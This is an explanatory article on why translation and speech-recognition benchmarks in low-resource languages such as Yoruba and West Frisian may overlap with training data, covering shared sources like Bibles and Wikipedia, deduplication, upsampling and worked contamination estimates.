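# Why evaluations in low-resource languages face a higher risk of test-data contamination

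## What is contamination, and why might small languages be more exposed to it?

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test material in a language model's training data. It makes test scores a less reliable measure of how well a model handles new material. Most research on the problem concerns English. Some researchers suspect that it is worse in languages with little published writing, because people writing tests and people collecting training text have few sources to choose from and end up using the same ones.

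### How test material gets into training data

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training, a shorter stage on selected examples, then teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions.

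Evaluators then run the model on a test set, or benchmark, which is a fixed collection of items with known answers, such as sentences paired with human translations or recordings paired with transcripts. A thousand test sentences, for example, serve as a sample of all the sentences users might enter. If training has already raised the probability of the answers to those test sentences, the sample is no longer representative, and the score is a poor measure of how well the model handles other sentences.

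*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes contamination as mostly inadvertent, because developers crawl so much of the web that they can hardly keep test data out or notice when it has got in. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, distinguishes several forms: word-for-word copies of test items, paraphrases of them, the documents they came from, and web pages discussing the benchmark. Source documents seem especially relevant to small languages. If a test author takes sentences from an encyclopedia and a developer trains on that encyclopedia, the test is contaminated even if the test file itself never went online.

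### Exposure and score inflation

*Exposure* means that a test item was in the model's training data, whether or not this changed the model's score. *Score inflation* is the part of a test score that comes from exposure and would disappear on equally hard unseen items.

Exposure to test data inflates a model's score only if it leads the model to succeed on an item it would otherwise have failed. Suppose a translation test contains a sentence whose correct English version is "The ferry to the island leaves at nine", and the pretraining corpus includes a tourist website with both the original sentence and this translation. The model has been exposed to the answer, but this doesn't inflate its score if it could already translate such a simple sentence, or if seeing the pair once among billions of sentences had so little effect that it still gets "ferry" wrong.

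Suppose a test has 100 sentences, and 20 of them were in the training data. Of those 20, the model would have translated 14 correctly anyway, still gets 3 wrong, and gets 3 right only because it saw them in training. The overlap is 20%, and the inflation is 3 points. If each item is simply right or wrong, and seeing one item does not help with the others, the inflation can be anything up to the overlap.

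Exposure to test data does not always inflate a model's scores permanently. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models whose pretraining data included five copies of test sets with clean versions of the same models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the contaminated model's score jumped on exposure, then fell back to the clean model's level as training continued. At the end of pretraining, there was no consistent, measurable gain. Post-training could widen the gap again, by up to 4% for the smallest model, so a model that looks unaffected at one stage may show inflated scores later. The study tested mathematics and programming, and its results may not apply to translating or transcribing a language that is rare in a model's training data.

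The usual terms, memorisation and exploitation, come from Magar and Schwartz. A model memorises an item when it stores it, and exploits the item when what it stored changes its answer. *Excess Separability* recounts their finding that a model can memorise an item without exploiting it.

### Measuring overlap and scores

The standard way to find exposure is to look for *n-gram matches*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens that occur in both a test item and the training data. If a web page reads "On Sundays the ferry to the island leaves at noon", it shares seven consecutive words, a 7-gram, with the test sentence above. A search for 8-grams would miss this match.

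*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents training text machine-translated into 36 languages, describes a typical search for contamination. The developers standardize the format of the test items, split them into tokens and index every run of 8 to 13 tokens. They then process each training document the same way and look up its runs in the index. There is no agreed threshold, and Sainz and colleagues list searches for 13-grams, for 50 identical characters and for whole matching strings. The choice matters for short sentences because a strict search for 13-word runs can never flag an eight-word sentence.

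Overlap rates counted in tokens are hard to compare across languages or tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens), because a 13-token run may cover much less text in one than in another. *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) found that a tokeniser built for Somali needed 40.2% fewer tokens than a GPT-4 tokeniser for the same Somali sentences.

Two scores come up constantly in this field. *BLEU* grades translations from 0 to 100 by counting word sequences shared with a reference translation. Take "The boat to the island leaves at nine", measured against the ferry sentence. It matches 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 triples and 3 of 5 runs of four. BLEU multiplies those fractions and takes the fourth root:

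$$100\times\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{5}\right)^{1/4}\approx 71$$

(There is also a penalty for translations shorter than the reference, which does not apply here.) On a contaminated test, a model that reproduces the reference from memory scores 100, while a model that produces a good translation in different words loses points.

*Word error rate* (WER) is a measure of errors in automatic speech recognition (ASR), so lower is better. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) give a real example in West Frisian in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR*. The nine-word reference is "der wiene mar sa'n tweintich minsken op de ynformaasjejûn", or "There were only about twenty people at the information evening."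 The recogniser produced "de wine mat sa'n tweintich minsken op de ynformaasje jûn". The first three words are wrong, and splitting the last word counts as one substitution and one insertion. That makes five errors against nine words, a WER of 56%.

With a list of matches and a set of scores in hand, the obvious next step is to compare matched items with unmatched ones. *HRM-Text* (2026), which introduces a small language model, does this with a statistical test. The developers first search for 13-gram and 20-gram matches, then sort the test items into four overlapping groups according to how much of each item matched. For a group of *k* items with average score $\bar{X}$, they compute

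$$Z_k=\frac{\bar{X}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the expected average score for a sample of that size, and $\sigma_k$ measures how much such averages vary by chance. They count contamination as having helped only if $Z_k$ is more than 2 away from zero in all four groups. Their 0.6-billion-parameter version showed no significant effect at either match length.

Comparing scores on matched and clean test items can mislead, because the matched items may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to exposure. In *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026), a model translating ancient Egyptian into German scored 77.9 BLEU on the 16 test items whose 8-grams all occurred in the training data, and 39.6 on the 25 clean items. The 38-point difference may not all be inflation, because offering formulae and divine epithets recur across thousands of inscriptions, and stock phrases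 are probably easier to translate. When the researchers retrained the model without the documents that the test items came from, the score on the matched items fell only to 73.3. This result is inconclusive too, because half of the matched translations were still in the training data through other documents, and the whole test had only 50 items.

A cleaner method is to control exposure directly. *LeakScale* (2026) contrasts detection methods, which try to determine afterwards whether a model saw the test items, with experiments that deliberately add test items to the training data and estimate the effect on the score. Outsiders cannot run these experiments on commercial models because they do not have access to training.

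### What makes a language low-resource

A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text or recorded speech to train on, however many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 papers on such languages, found no consensus on the term's definition. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but some papers used a lack of software tools or a small number of native speakers.

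West Frisian, spoken in the north of the Netherlands, is a low-resource language by almost any definition. Hao and colleagues put the number of speakers at about 400,000. Much of the text in pretraining corpora comes from the web archives of an organisation called Common Crawl. Its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) lists West Frisian at 0.0032% of a 2025 crawl and Danish at 0.44%.

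Yoruba, a West African language, has about 46 million speakers according to *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages. That is more than a hundred times as many as West Frisian. Yet *UnifiedCrawl* (2024), a project to extract text in low-resource languages from Common Crawl, put Yoruba at less than 0.004% of a 2023 archive, about the same share as West Frisian. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined three large text collections to train models for African languages and obtained 258 million tokens of Yoruba, compared with 5.3 billion of Afrikaans.

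Yoruba is not an exception. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, calculate that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a widely used multilingual web corpus that excludes English. They caution that their results depend heavily on the software that identifies each page's language, so the smallest percentages are best read as rough estimates.

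### The claim and its three parts

Hao and colleagues write that low-resource languages usually have little text and that this text comes from a few widely used sources, "which increases the probability of data contamination". They use this point to explain why they tested speech recognition on unpublished Frisian sentences as well as on a public dataset. The reasoning is plausible, but they cite no evidence for it and don't test it themselves. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) also notes in passing that text in these languages comes from a few sources, naming religious texts, government documents and Wikipedia.

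The claim that small languages are more exposed is hard to establish because it is comparative, and English tests also leak badly. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for very large corpora, reports that 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, appear in one web corpus. English tests might even be more exposed, contrary to what Hao and colleagues suggest, because people copy, repost and discuss famous English benchmarks all over the web, and few people do that with a Frisian test set. To show that small languages run the higher risk, one would have to show that shared sources cause more contamination than this copying does.

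The argument has three parts, and each is testable:

1. The available text in a low-resource language comes from a small number of sources.
2. As a result, test items turn up in training data more often than they do in languages with plenty of text.
3. As a result of that overlap, test scores in low-resource languages are inflated.

Text in a language may be scarce without coming from only a few sources. Yoruba's 258 million tokens could come from thousands of websites or mostly from a handful, and researchers would have to count the sources to find out. Even if a few sources dominate, the test data may not overlap with the training data, because test authors can write new sentences and developers can search for test items and delete them before training. To compare overlap, researchers need to run the same kind of search in large and small languages, with a match length that is fair to both.

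The step from overlap to inflated scores is the least certain, because there are reasonable arguments in both directions. A model that barely knows Yoruba may retain nothing useful from one Yoruba sentence. But it would get most unseen Yoruba sentences wrong, so anything it does retain could raise its score more than it would in English, where the model would often have been right anyway.

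## Where does the available text in a small language come from?

In most of the languages that web crawls reach, the text comes mainly from Bible sites and Wikipedia. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built the *FineWeb2* corpus from the non-English pages in 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, dating from 2013 to April 2024. They sorted the pages by language and script, so Arabic in Arabic script and Arabic in Latin letters count as two. In 1,320 of the corpus's 1,868 language-script pairs (70%), more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites.

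### Bibles and Wikipedia in web crawls

To get that figure, Penedo and colleagues counted each low-resource language's documents by website. They then averaged each site's share across languages, which highlighted sites that supply text in many languages, and labelled the top ones by hand. Four are Wikipedia and related sites, including Wiktionary and Wikisource. About 40 are Bible sites, from large ones like Bible Gateway to regional ones with scriptures for Papua New Guinea, Myanmar or the Torres Strait. Wikipedia made up only a small fraction of most languages' corpora, with some exceptions. Bible text made up a large part of many of the smaller corpora.

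The labels are a little rough because they apply to whole sites. The Bible list includes the sites of the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which also publish magazines and lessons, while a Bible on an unlisted site counts as ordinary web text. Each document also counts once, whether it is a page with a whole chapter of Genesis or a one-line Wikipedia article. The Bible's lead over Wikipedia would probably be larger if counted in words.

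A bigger worry is that the 70% figure gives every language-script pair equal weight, even though many of the corpora are tiny. Only 1,226 pairs have more than 100 documents, and some of the others have fewer than 20. A corpus of 15 pages can easily be entirely Bible text. But tiny corpora can't account for the whole result. Even if all 642 of the smallest are mostly Bible or Wikipedia text, so are at least 678 of the other 1,226, or 55%.

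The same arithmetic doesn't show where the 474 pairs with more than 1,000 documents get most of their text. Given these totals, all of them could get it from elsewhere. People tend to build tests for the better-supplied languages, so the 70% is a better guide to untested languages than to those with their own benchmarks.

The Bible dominates the available text in the smallest languages because it is long and because missionaries and Bible societies have translated it into far more languages than any encyclopedia covers. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019), which compares how well models predict different languages, used 106 Bibles in 62 languages, at roughly 700,000 words for some 26,000 verses.

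A Bible verse is about as long as a sentence and has the same number in every translation, so anyone can line up two translations verse by verse. Translators have also put the New Testament into many more languages than the Old, which means that many languages have the same part of the Bible.

For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) gathered text in 1,572 languages from 24 multilingual sources to study what happens when a model trains on several languages at once. Of these languages, 1,329 had at least 100,000 tokens, which the researchers attributed largely to Bible translations. Only 252 had the 1.5 million tokens that their experiments needed.

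### Text that crawls miss or mislabel

A count of crawled pages can be wrong if the crawler missed a page or software assigned it to the wrong language. Both problems affect African languages. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) puts their share of Common Crawl at 0.057% of pages. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026).

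The 0.057% figure is probably too low, because Common Crawl's software recognises only 28 African languages and Africans speak more than 2,000. Data Science for Social Impact, a research group at the University of Pretoria, sorts the missing text into mislabelled, uncrawled and never online. Its examples of mislabelling are a Hausa page marked as Arabic and a Chichewa forum post marked as English. Developers select pages by label, so someone collecting Hausa or Chichewa text would miss both.

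To find uncrawled text, the group asked speakers for help, and 85 contributors in 19 countries compiled 700 web addresses for 34 languages as starting points for the crawler. Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl then gained 343,000 African-language pages. The number of Setswana pages rose by 279% from the previous crawl, Sango pages by 259% and Luganda pages by 160%. So part of the apparent scarcity came from which sites the crawler had been visiting.

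The gain looks smaller after checking. Of 892,000 shortlisted pages in the enlarged crawl, the group confirmed 109,062, about 12%, as African-language text. It required two language identifiers to agree on each page, which may have excluded some genuine pages in languages that the identifiers handle badly. Nobody can estimate from a web archive how much text was never online.

Even after pooling this crawl with the main open collections, the group had very little text for most languages. The pool has 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages, but Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of it. It has fewer than a million tokens for each of 173 languages, probably less than a complete Bible would supply.

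### What labelling errors do to the counts

The usual tests of language identifiers overestimate their accuracy on web pages for many languages, according to *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026). Those tests consist of clean and often professionally translated text, so the researchers recruited speakers to label real web text line by line in 109 language varieties. This new test may still overestimate accuracy, because the researchers used existing identifiers to find pages for the volunteers, and text that the identifiers never recognise had little chance of being included.

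When a small language is related to a much larger one, even a low error rate in language identification can fill its corpus with text in the larger language. Suppose a crawl holds a million Dutch pages and a thousand West Frisian ones, and an identifier labels 99% of each correctly and the rest as the other language. It labels 990 Frisian pages as Frisian, along with 10,000 Dutch ones. The "Frisian" corpus has 10,990 pages, and 91% of them are Dutch.

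The numbers here are invented, but Penedo and colleagues report that pages in the wrong language sometimes make up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. To remove them, they listed words that are common in one language and rare in others, then measured the share of documents containing none of those words. This share was above 10% in roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, and they filtered those corpora. In a manual check of three languages, the filter raised the share of correctly labelled pages by almost 30% for some.

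Pages wrongly labelled as being in a small language make that language look better supplied with text than it is. They can come from anywhere on the web, so they also lower the Bible's share of the corpus. Pages in the language that the identifier misses probably raise that share. Many identifiers are trained mostly on religious text for their smaller languages, and one trained only on scripture is likely to recognise religious text more easily than secular text. If so, the 70% figure exaggerates how much of these languages' writing on the web is biblical.

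The figure may not exaggerate the Bible's place in training data, because developers select pages with the same kind of software, so their corpora also lack whatever an identifier misses. The makeup of those corpora matters more for contamination than the makeup of the web.

There is more text to find. In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained small monolingual models for 350 languages. They searched for sources language by language and, for 106 languages, collected more text than FineWeb2 has, even though they used at most one gigabyte per language. They credit this partly to not relying on language identifiers alone.

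Some of that collection's sources are local, such as a newspaper in Evenki, a language of Siberia, and the proceedings of the legislature of Nunavut in northern Canada. This weakens the idea that every small language has only a Bible and a Wikipedia. It weakens the claim about shared sources less, because these datasets are public and a test author looking for Evenki text would probably find the same newspaper.

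### What small Wikipedias contain

Wikipedia has more than 340 active language editions, but their article counts can be misleading. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2026) cleaned every edition except English with steps that developers normally reserve for messy web pages. They deleted characters from the wrong writing system, then identical articles, then nearly identical ones. This removed 12% of all characters and 29% of all articles, almost all of them near-duplicates.

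| Edition | Articles | Removed as duplicates | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 6.1 million | 80% | 88 words |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% | 42 words |
| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% | 52 words |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% | 40 words |
| Yoruba | 33,819 | almost 60% | 10 words |

The Yoruba figure covers only articles that were identical to another. Many of them contain only the word *Ìtokasí* ("Reference"). In the Dagbani edition, from northern Ghana, 48 pages about different places have the same one-sentence text. The Pangasinan edition, from the Philippines, has a series of articles on the country's regions that differ in little more than name, population and area.

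Programs called bots wrote many of these articles by filling in templates. The audit uses earlier estimates that bots created 99% of the articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, 90% in neighbouring Waray and 68% in Swedish. Editions with more bot-written articles also tended to lose more to the duplicate filter. The problem also affects larger languages such as Swedish, but Swedish has plenty of other text.

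Machine translation is harder to measure. Tatariya and colleagues found that the Assamese Wikipedia article on Alexander Fleming was mostly a direct copy of the English one, and they link such cases to translation tools that leave whole sections mistranslated or untranslated. Their filter could detect the English text because Assamese uses a different script. It would miss English text in the Yoruba edition, since both languages use the Latin script, and it can't detect bad Yoruba. Earlier researchers concluded that non-native speakers apparently wrote much of the Yoruba and Twi editions, without the accent marks that readers need.

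A small edition can still be a good one. The median West Frisian article has 231 words, compared with 168 for the median Italian article, and the audit puts West Frisian in the best of its four quality groups. That group also includes 113 editions in languages with the least data. The danger of drawing on the same few pages is probably greater for Yoruba, where anyone who wants full paragraphs has to skip most of the encyclopedia.

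### One text in many collections

A developer can combine five corpora and still have only one or two original sources. Take the Yoruba article on the Baluch people, which the audit mentions because the Yoruba article on their language is largely identical. It could plausibly travel like this:

1. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, includes the article in its regular dump, a downloadable copy of the whole edition.
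2. Common Crawl copies the live page, perhaps in several snapshots.
3. A mirror site republishes the article, as Wikipedia's licence allows, with menus and advertisements around it. Common Crawl copies that page too.
4. The builders of FineWeb2 and of two other web corpora, MADLAD-400 and GlotCC, each extract the text from Common Crawl with their own software, so their versions differ slightly.
5. A team working on African languages pools these corpora and adds the Wikipedia dump.

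Data Science for Social Impact built its collection by combining existing sources, mainly FineWeb2, MADLAD-400, GlotCC and Wikipedia. The same Bible verse can enter a collection more than once, since several Bible sites may carry the same translation. Chang and colleagues started their 2023 collection with OSCAR, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl. They added Wikipedia, a set of Bible translations and other sources only for languages with fewer than a million lines in OSCAR, so only those languages got a mix of older and newer copies of the same text.

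The additions included FLORES-200, a translation test set in about 200 languages, as ordinary text. For *Goldfish*, Chang and colleagues merged the 2023 collection with MADLAD-400 and another compilation, Glot500. This time they left out FLORES-200 and any languages whose only text was a Bible.

All these teams remove duplicates, but each method misses some copies. Data Science for Social Impact removed about a million exact duplicates from 26.6 million documents, but an exact comparison misses a copy that has an extra heading. Chang and colleagues instead removed repeated runs of 100 bytes, roughly 100 letters in English, from their two collections. That catches a long verse that appears in two different pages, but the 38-character sentence "The ferry to the island leaves at nine" can survive in both if the words around it differ.

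FineWeb2's method, MinHash, looks for documents that are mostly the same. The software splits each document into runs of five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs found in either. To avoid comparing every pair in full, the software computes 112 short fingerprints per document, in 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if all the fingerprints in any one group match. Each fingerprint matches with probability *s*, so the chance of catching a pair is

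$$1-(1-s^{8})^{14}$$

The chance of finding a match is about 99% at a similarity of 0.85 and about 5% at 0.5. If a mirror site's page contains the whole article and an equal amount of other text, the similarity is about 0.5, and both copies will usually stay in the corpus. Copies of very short articles are even harder to catch. A ten-word article has six runs of five words, and adding 30 words of leftover menu text would lower the similarity to 6 out of 36, at which the method almost never finds a match.

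Leaving the Wikipedia dump out of a training corpus doesn't exclude Wikipedia's text. When Tatariya and colleagues tried to train a DeepSeek model further on small Wikipedias, it was predicting the text well within the first few hundred steps, and they concluded that it had seen Wikipedia before. A model can also predict text well because it knows the language, but they found that models of this kind perform poorly in the low-resource languages they studied, so earlier exposure is the likelier explanation.

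## How does scarcity put test sentences into training data?

Suppose someone needs several hundred reusable sentences for a translation test in a small language, and takes most from Wikipedia, some from a Bible translation and the rest from a local news site. A developer who gathers all the text they can find in that language for training will probably collect most of those sentences too.

### How much overlap to expect

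The overlap depends on where the test author looked and on how much of each source the developer has. If $q(s)$ is the share of test sentences that come from source *s*, and $c(s)$ is the share of that source that the corpus contains, then

$$\text{expected contaminated share}=\sum_s q(s)\,c(s)$$

If half of a test came from a source that the corpus contains in full, and the other half from a source it lacks, the test would be 50% contaminated. The table below applies the formula to one small and one large language, using invented numbers.

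| Source | Share of the source in the corpus, *c* | Share of the small-language test, *q* | Share of the large-language test, *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Bible | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 |
| News sites | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Printed books | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

For the small language, the sum is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.85. For the large one, it is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.29.

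The two corpora contain the same share of each source, so the whole difference in contamination comes from the test authors' choices. Wikipedia is in nearly every corpus for large languages too, and a large-language test with the same mix of sources as the small-language test would also be 85% contaminated. Scarcity raises contamination mainly by giving test authors fewer other sources of sentences.

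Real corpora match this description fairly well. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for classifying and searching text in over 1,800 languages. Its training data included FineWeb2, which already contains Wikipedia pages, and a separate copy of Wikipedia for 60 languages, mostly larger ones. This copy made up 0.2% of the training text at first and 9.2% in one version of the final phase.

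English tests built from Wikipedia also leak. SQuAD, a reading test, uses Wikipedia passages, and *Infini-gram mini* reports that 40.1% of them appear in DCLM-baseline, a corpus of filtered web pages. Although this was the highest rate in that corpus among the study's 24 benchmarks, it is well below 100%, so a *c* of 1.0 for Wikipedia is probably realistic only when developers add Wikipedia's own dump or keep nearly everything they crawl.

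Developers often keep nearly all the text they find in small languages. *Apertus* (2025), which documents a multilingual model, describes quality filters for only the 20 languages with the most text in its web data, because the amount of text drops quickly after those. So scarcity can also raise *c*, especially for sources like news sites that a stricter developer might have thinned out.

The formula could underestimate the overlap because it assumes that test authors and developers choose pages within a source independently, when both probably prefer the same ones. Suppose a developer's filters remove half of the Yoruba Wikipedia, mostly ten-word stubs. Test authors have no use for the stubs either, so for the articles they would use, *c* is close to 1 rather than 0.5.

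How developers tune their filters may strengthen this effect. For one group of quality filters, Penedo and colleagues set each threshold to remove a tenth of the language's Wikipedia, so text that resembles a typical article tends to pass. For languages without a Wikipedia, they used the text collection used to build their language identifier. In *AFROSCOPE*, a study of language identification in Africa, Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026) calculate that religious texts, mainly Bible translations, supply 73.1% of that collection's sentences in African languages.

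### When test authors write or translate instead

Scarcity of usable text can also lead test authors to have an existing English test translated instead of drawing on shared sources. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and counted each language in each dataset as one case. In 56% of cases, the test was a translation from English. About 20% of cases in the least-resourced group of languages used native text, compared with about 40% in the best-resourced group.

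A new translation starts with *c* at zero because no corpus contains it yet, even if the English original is widely available online. Its *c* rises only when someone publishes the test and crawlers or dataset builders collect it. So shared sources directly affect only a minority of tests in the smallest languages.

It also matters which part of a test item a shared source contains. A Wikipedia page with a Yoruba test sentence contains only the question if the task is to translate the sentence into English, but it contains the answer if the task is to translate from English into Yoruba. In speech recognition, the answer is the transcript, so if the test recording is of someone reading from Wikipedia, the page contains the answer word for word. Bible translations can provide both the question and the answer for a translation item, because their numbered verses can be matched across languages.

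### How often the model sees each sentence

A sentence that appears once in the corpus may be used in training once, a hundred times or not at all. Developers usually upsample small languages, meaning they train the model on this text more often than it occurs in the corpus. Otherwise, it would make up very little of the training data. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to balance languages, gives the example of mC4, a web corpus with over 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba.

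The standard method is temperature sampling. Developers give a language with share *p* of the corpus a share of training in proportion to $p^{\alpha}$, where α is between 0 and 1. Dividing by the amount of text in the language gives the number of times that the model sees each token:

$$\text{exposures per token}\;\propto\;\frac{p^{\alpha}}{p}=p^{\alpha-1}$$

With α = 1, every language keeps its natural share and the model sees all tokens equally often. With α = 0, every language gets the same amount of training, however little text it has. Two widely used multilingual models, XLM-R and mT5, were trained with α = 0.3.

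If one language's corpus is 1,000 times as large as another's, α = 0.3 gives the larger language only $1000^{0.3}\approx 8$ times as much training. The model therefore sees each token of the smaller language $1000^{0.7}\approx 126$ times as often as each token of the larger one. With α = 0.7, as in the earlier mBERT model, it sees each one only about 8 times as often.

For English and Yoruba in mC4, the same calculation with α = 0.3 gives a factor of about 3,000. Chung and colleagues calculated that a model trained on a trillion tokens would go through the text in the smallest languages more than 100 times. The English text comes to about 2.4 trillion tokens at four characters each, and the model would not be trained on most of it. A test sentence from the English Wikipedia could be in the corpus but never be used in training, while one from the Yoruba Wikipedia would be used many times.

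This much repetition can harm the model. Chung and colleagues tracked how well models of three sizes predicted Yoruba text kept out of training, and the largest model's predictions clearly got worse as the repeats accumulated. This is called overfitting, where a model keeps improving on sentences it has seen while getting worse on new ones. Evaluators would worry about overfitting on test sentences, but *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that even 100 copies of test items did not inflate scores in three languages that were otherwise absent from pretraining.

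### How developers limit repetition

Chung and colleagues proposed capping the number of passes through any language's text. Their method, UniMax, starts with the smallest language and assigns it an equal share of the training budget. If that share would require more passes than the cap allows, the language gets only enough budget to reach the cap, and the rest goes to the other languages.

Suppose three languages have 5, 20 and 1,000 units of text, the budget is 100 units and the cap is four passes:

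1. An equal share would be 33 units, which is more than four passes through the smallest language. It gets 20 units, or four passes.
2. The remaining 80 units make 40 for each of the other two. The middle language can use 40 units in two passes.
3. The largest language gets the last 40 units, which cover 4% of its text.

The cap prevents extreme repetition, but a sentence in the smallest language still appears in training 100 times as often, on average, as one in the largest.

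Yu and colleagues used UniMax for their African models, with a limit of five passes. They made four passes over their 258 million tokens of Yoruba, for a total of 1.03 billion training tokens. They had 2.92 billion tokens of Swahili but trained on only 1.07 billion, a little over a third of the text. The average Yoruba sentence therefore appeared about 11 times as often as the average Swahili one, even though Swahili is not a large language by global standards. The researchers started from existing models such as Gemma 3, and these figures exclude the text used to train those models.

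Other developers have chosen similar limits. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) describes models that made six passes through most of their languages, 4.5 through Estonian and one through Swedish and Persian. Marone and colleagues wanted to avoid more than five passes, so they introduced more than 1,700 small languages only in the last phase of training. They also lowered α from 0.7 to 0.5 and then to 0.3 during training. The developers of the Apertus model kept each language in their web data at its natural frequency instead of upsampling small ones.

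Adding low-resource languages only at the end of training means the model sees their text fewer times, but always shortly before training finishes. That timing could matter because *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* found that the boost from seeing test items faded as training continued. The last phase of mmBERT's training used 100 billion of about 3 trillion tokens, which leaves little time for the boost to fade. These studies did not test this effect in a low-resource language.

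Repetition may well increase. The usual advice to stop at about four passes comes from experiments in which researchers repeated the entire corpus. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text. They found that 15 to 20 passes through the scarce part could be best, because the steady supply of fresh text delays overfitting. They calculate the number of passes as

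$$r=\frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tokens in the whole training run, *h* is the share that goes to the scarce language, and $D_{\text{target}}$ is the amount of text available in that language. For a 539-million-parameter model with 50 million tokens of scarce text, the best share was 1.9%. At about 54 billion training tokens, that comes to roughly 20 passes over that text.

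In most of these runs, the researchers made German scarce by limiting its text, but they report consistent results for Swahili. The best number of passes fell as models grew, and the largest model had only 805 million parameters, so commercial developers may do better with fewer passes. Sedova and colleagues judged the results by how well the models predicted unseen text. By that measure, 20 passes can be a good choice, but the model would then train on any test sentence in the scarce text 20 times.

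### Removing duplicates and putting them back

A cap on passes limits repetition only if each document appears once in the corpus. If an article appears five times, the model trains on it 20 times in four passes. Duplicate removal therefore matters, and FineWeb2 handles duplicates in two stages that have opposite effects.

In the first stage, Penedo and colleagues used MinHash to find groups of near-duplicate pages, kept one page from each group, and recorded the group's original size.

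In the second stage, which they call rehydration, Penedo and colleagues used those numbers to decide which pages to repeat. An earlier scheme repeated the most duplicated pages the most, up to ten times. Penedo and colleagues found that such pages were often of low quality, so they based the weights on their quality filters. For each group size, they calculated the share of pages that the filters removed. The size with the lowest removal rate got a weight of 10, sizes with a removal rate above the overall average got a weight of 1, and the rest got weights in between.

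For example, suppose the filters remove 40% of all pages, 20% of those that originally had three copies, 30% of those that had ten, and 45% of those that had no duplicates. Pages that had three copies then appear ten times in the rehydrated corpus, because their removal rate is the lowest. Pages that had ten copies appear five or six times, because their rate is halfway between the lowest and the average. Pages that had no duplicates appear once.

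Rehydration generally improved the models in tests on nine languages, including Swahili and Telugu, but it could also increase the exposure of test sentences. In most of the languages that the researchers checked, the filters removed fewer of the pages with a moderate number of copies than of those with none or very many, so rehydration repeats the moderately copied pages more. A decent Wikipedia article that a few other sites have republished seems likely to be one of these pages, and it is also the sort of page that a test author would choose. This is an inference from how the method works, since Penedo and colleagues did not count test sentences. Developers who use FineWeb2 without rehydration avoid the extra repeats.

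### Copies of famous benchmarks

Tests in high-resource languages face a different risk, because people copy the popular ones. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that new benchmarks spread so quickly through code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets that developers cannot reliably keep them out of training data. Restricting access to a test may not prevent this, since its items can still reach a model through other datasets.

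Some of the leaked items that *Infini-gram mini* traces, such as competition problems, were on the web before the test existed. Others appeared there later, when someone reused them in an online quiz or quoted them as examples in a blog post or paper. The mathematics test GSM8K is an example of the second route. DCLM-baseline, whose text runs to 2022, contained 0.2% of its questions, while a web crawl from January 2025 contained 5.5%. The share fell to 0.8% in the next crawl in the study.

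Copies of a benchmark expose more of the test than shared sources do because they often include the answers. Of the test items that heavily matched text in DCLM-baseline, 82.6% had both the question and the correct answer appear there exactly as in the test.

To include this route in the earlier formula, let *E* be the expected overlap through shared sources and *k* the chance that the corpus contains a later copy of a test item. If the two are independent, the contaminated share is

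$$1-(1-E)(1-k)$$

In the invented example, *E* was 0.85 for the small language and 0.29 for the large one. If *k* is 0.05 for the little-known small-language test and 0.5 for the famous large-language one, total contamination is 86% for the small language and 65% for the large one. The large language would need a *k* of about 0.8 to reach 86%. But if both tests consist of newly written sentences, *E* is zero for both, and the famous test is ten times as contaminated. So the large language could easily be more exposed in tests that do not draw on existing text.

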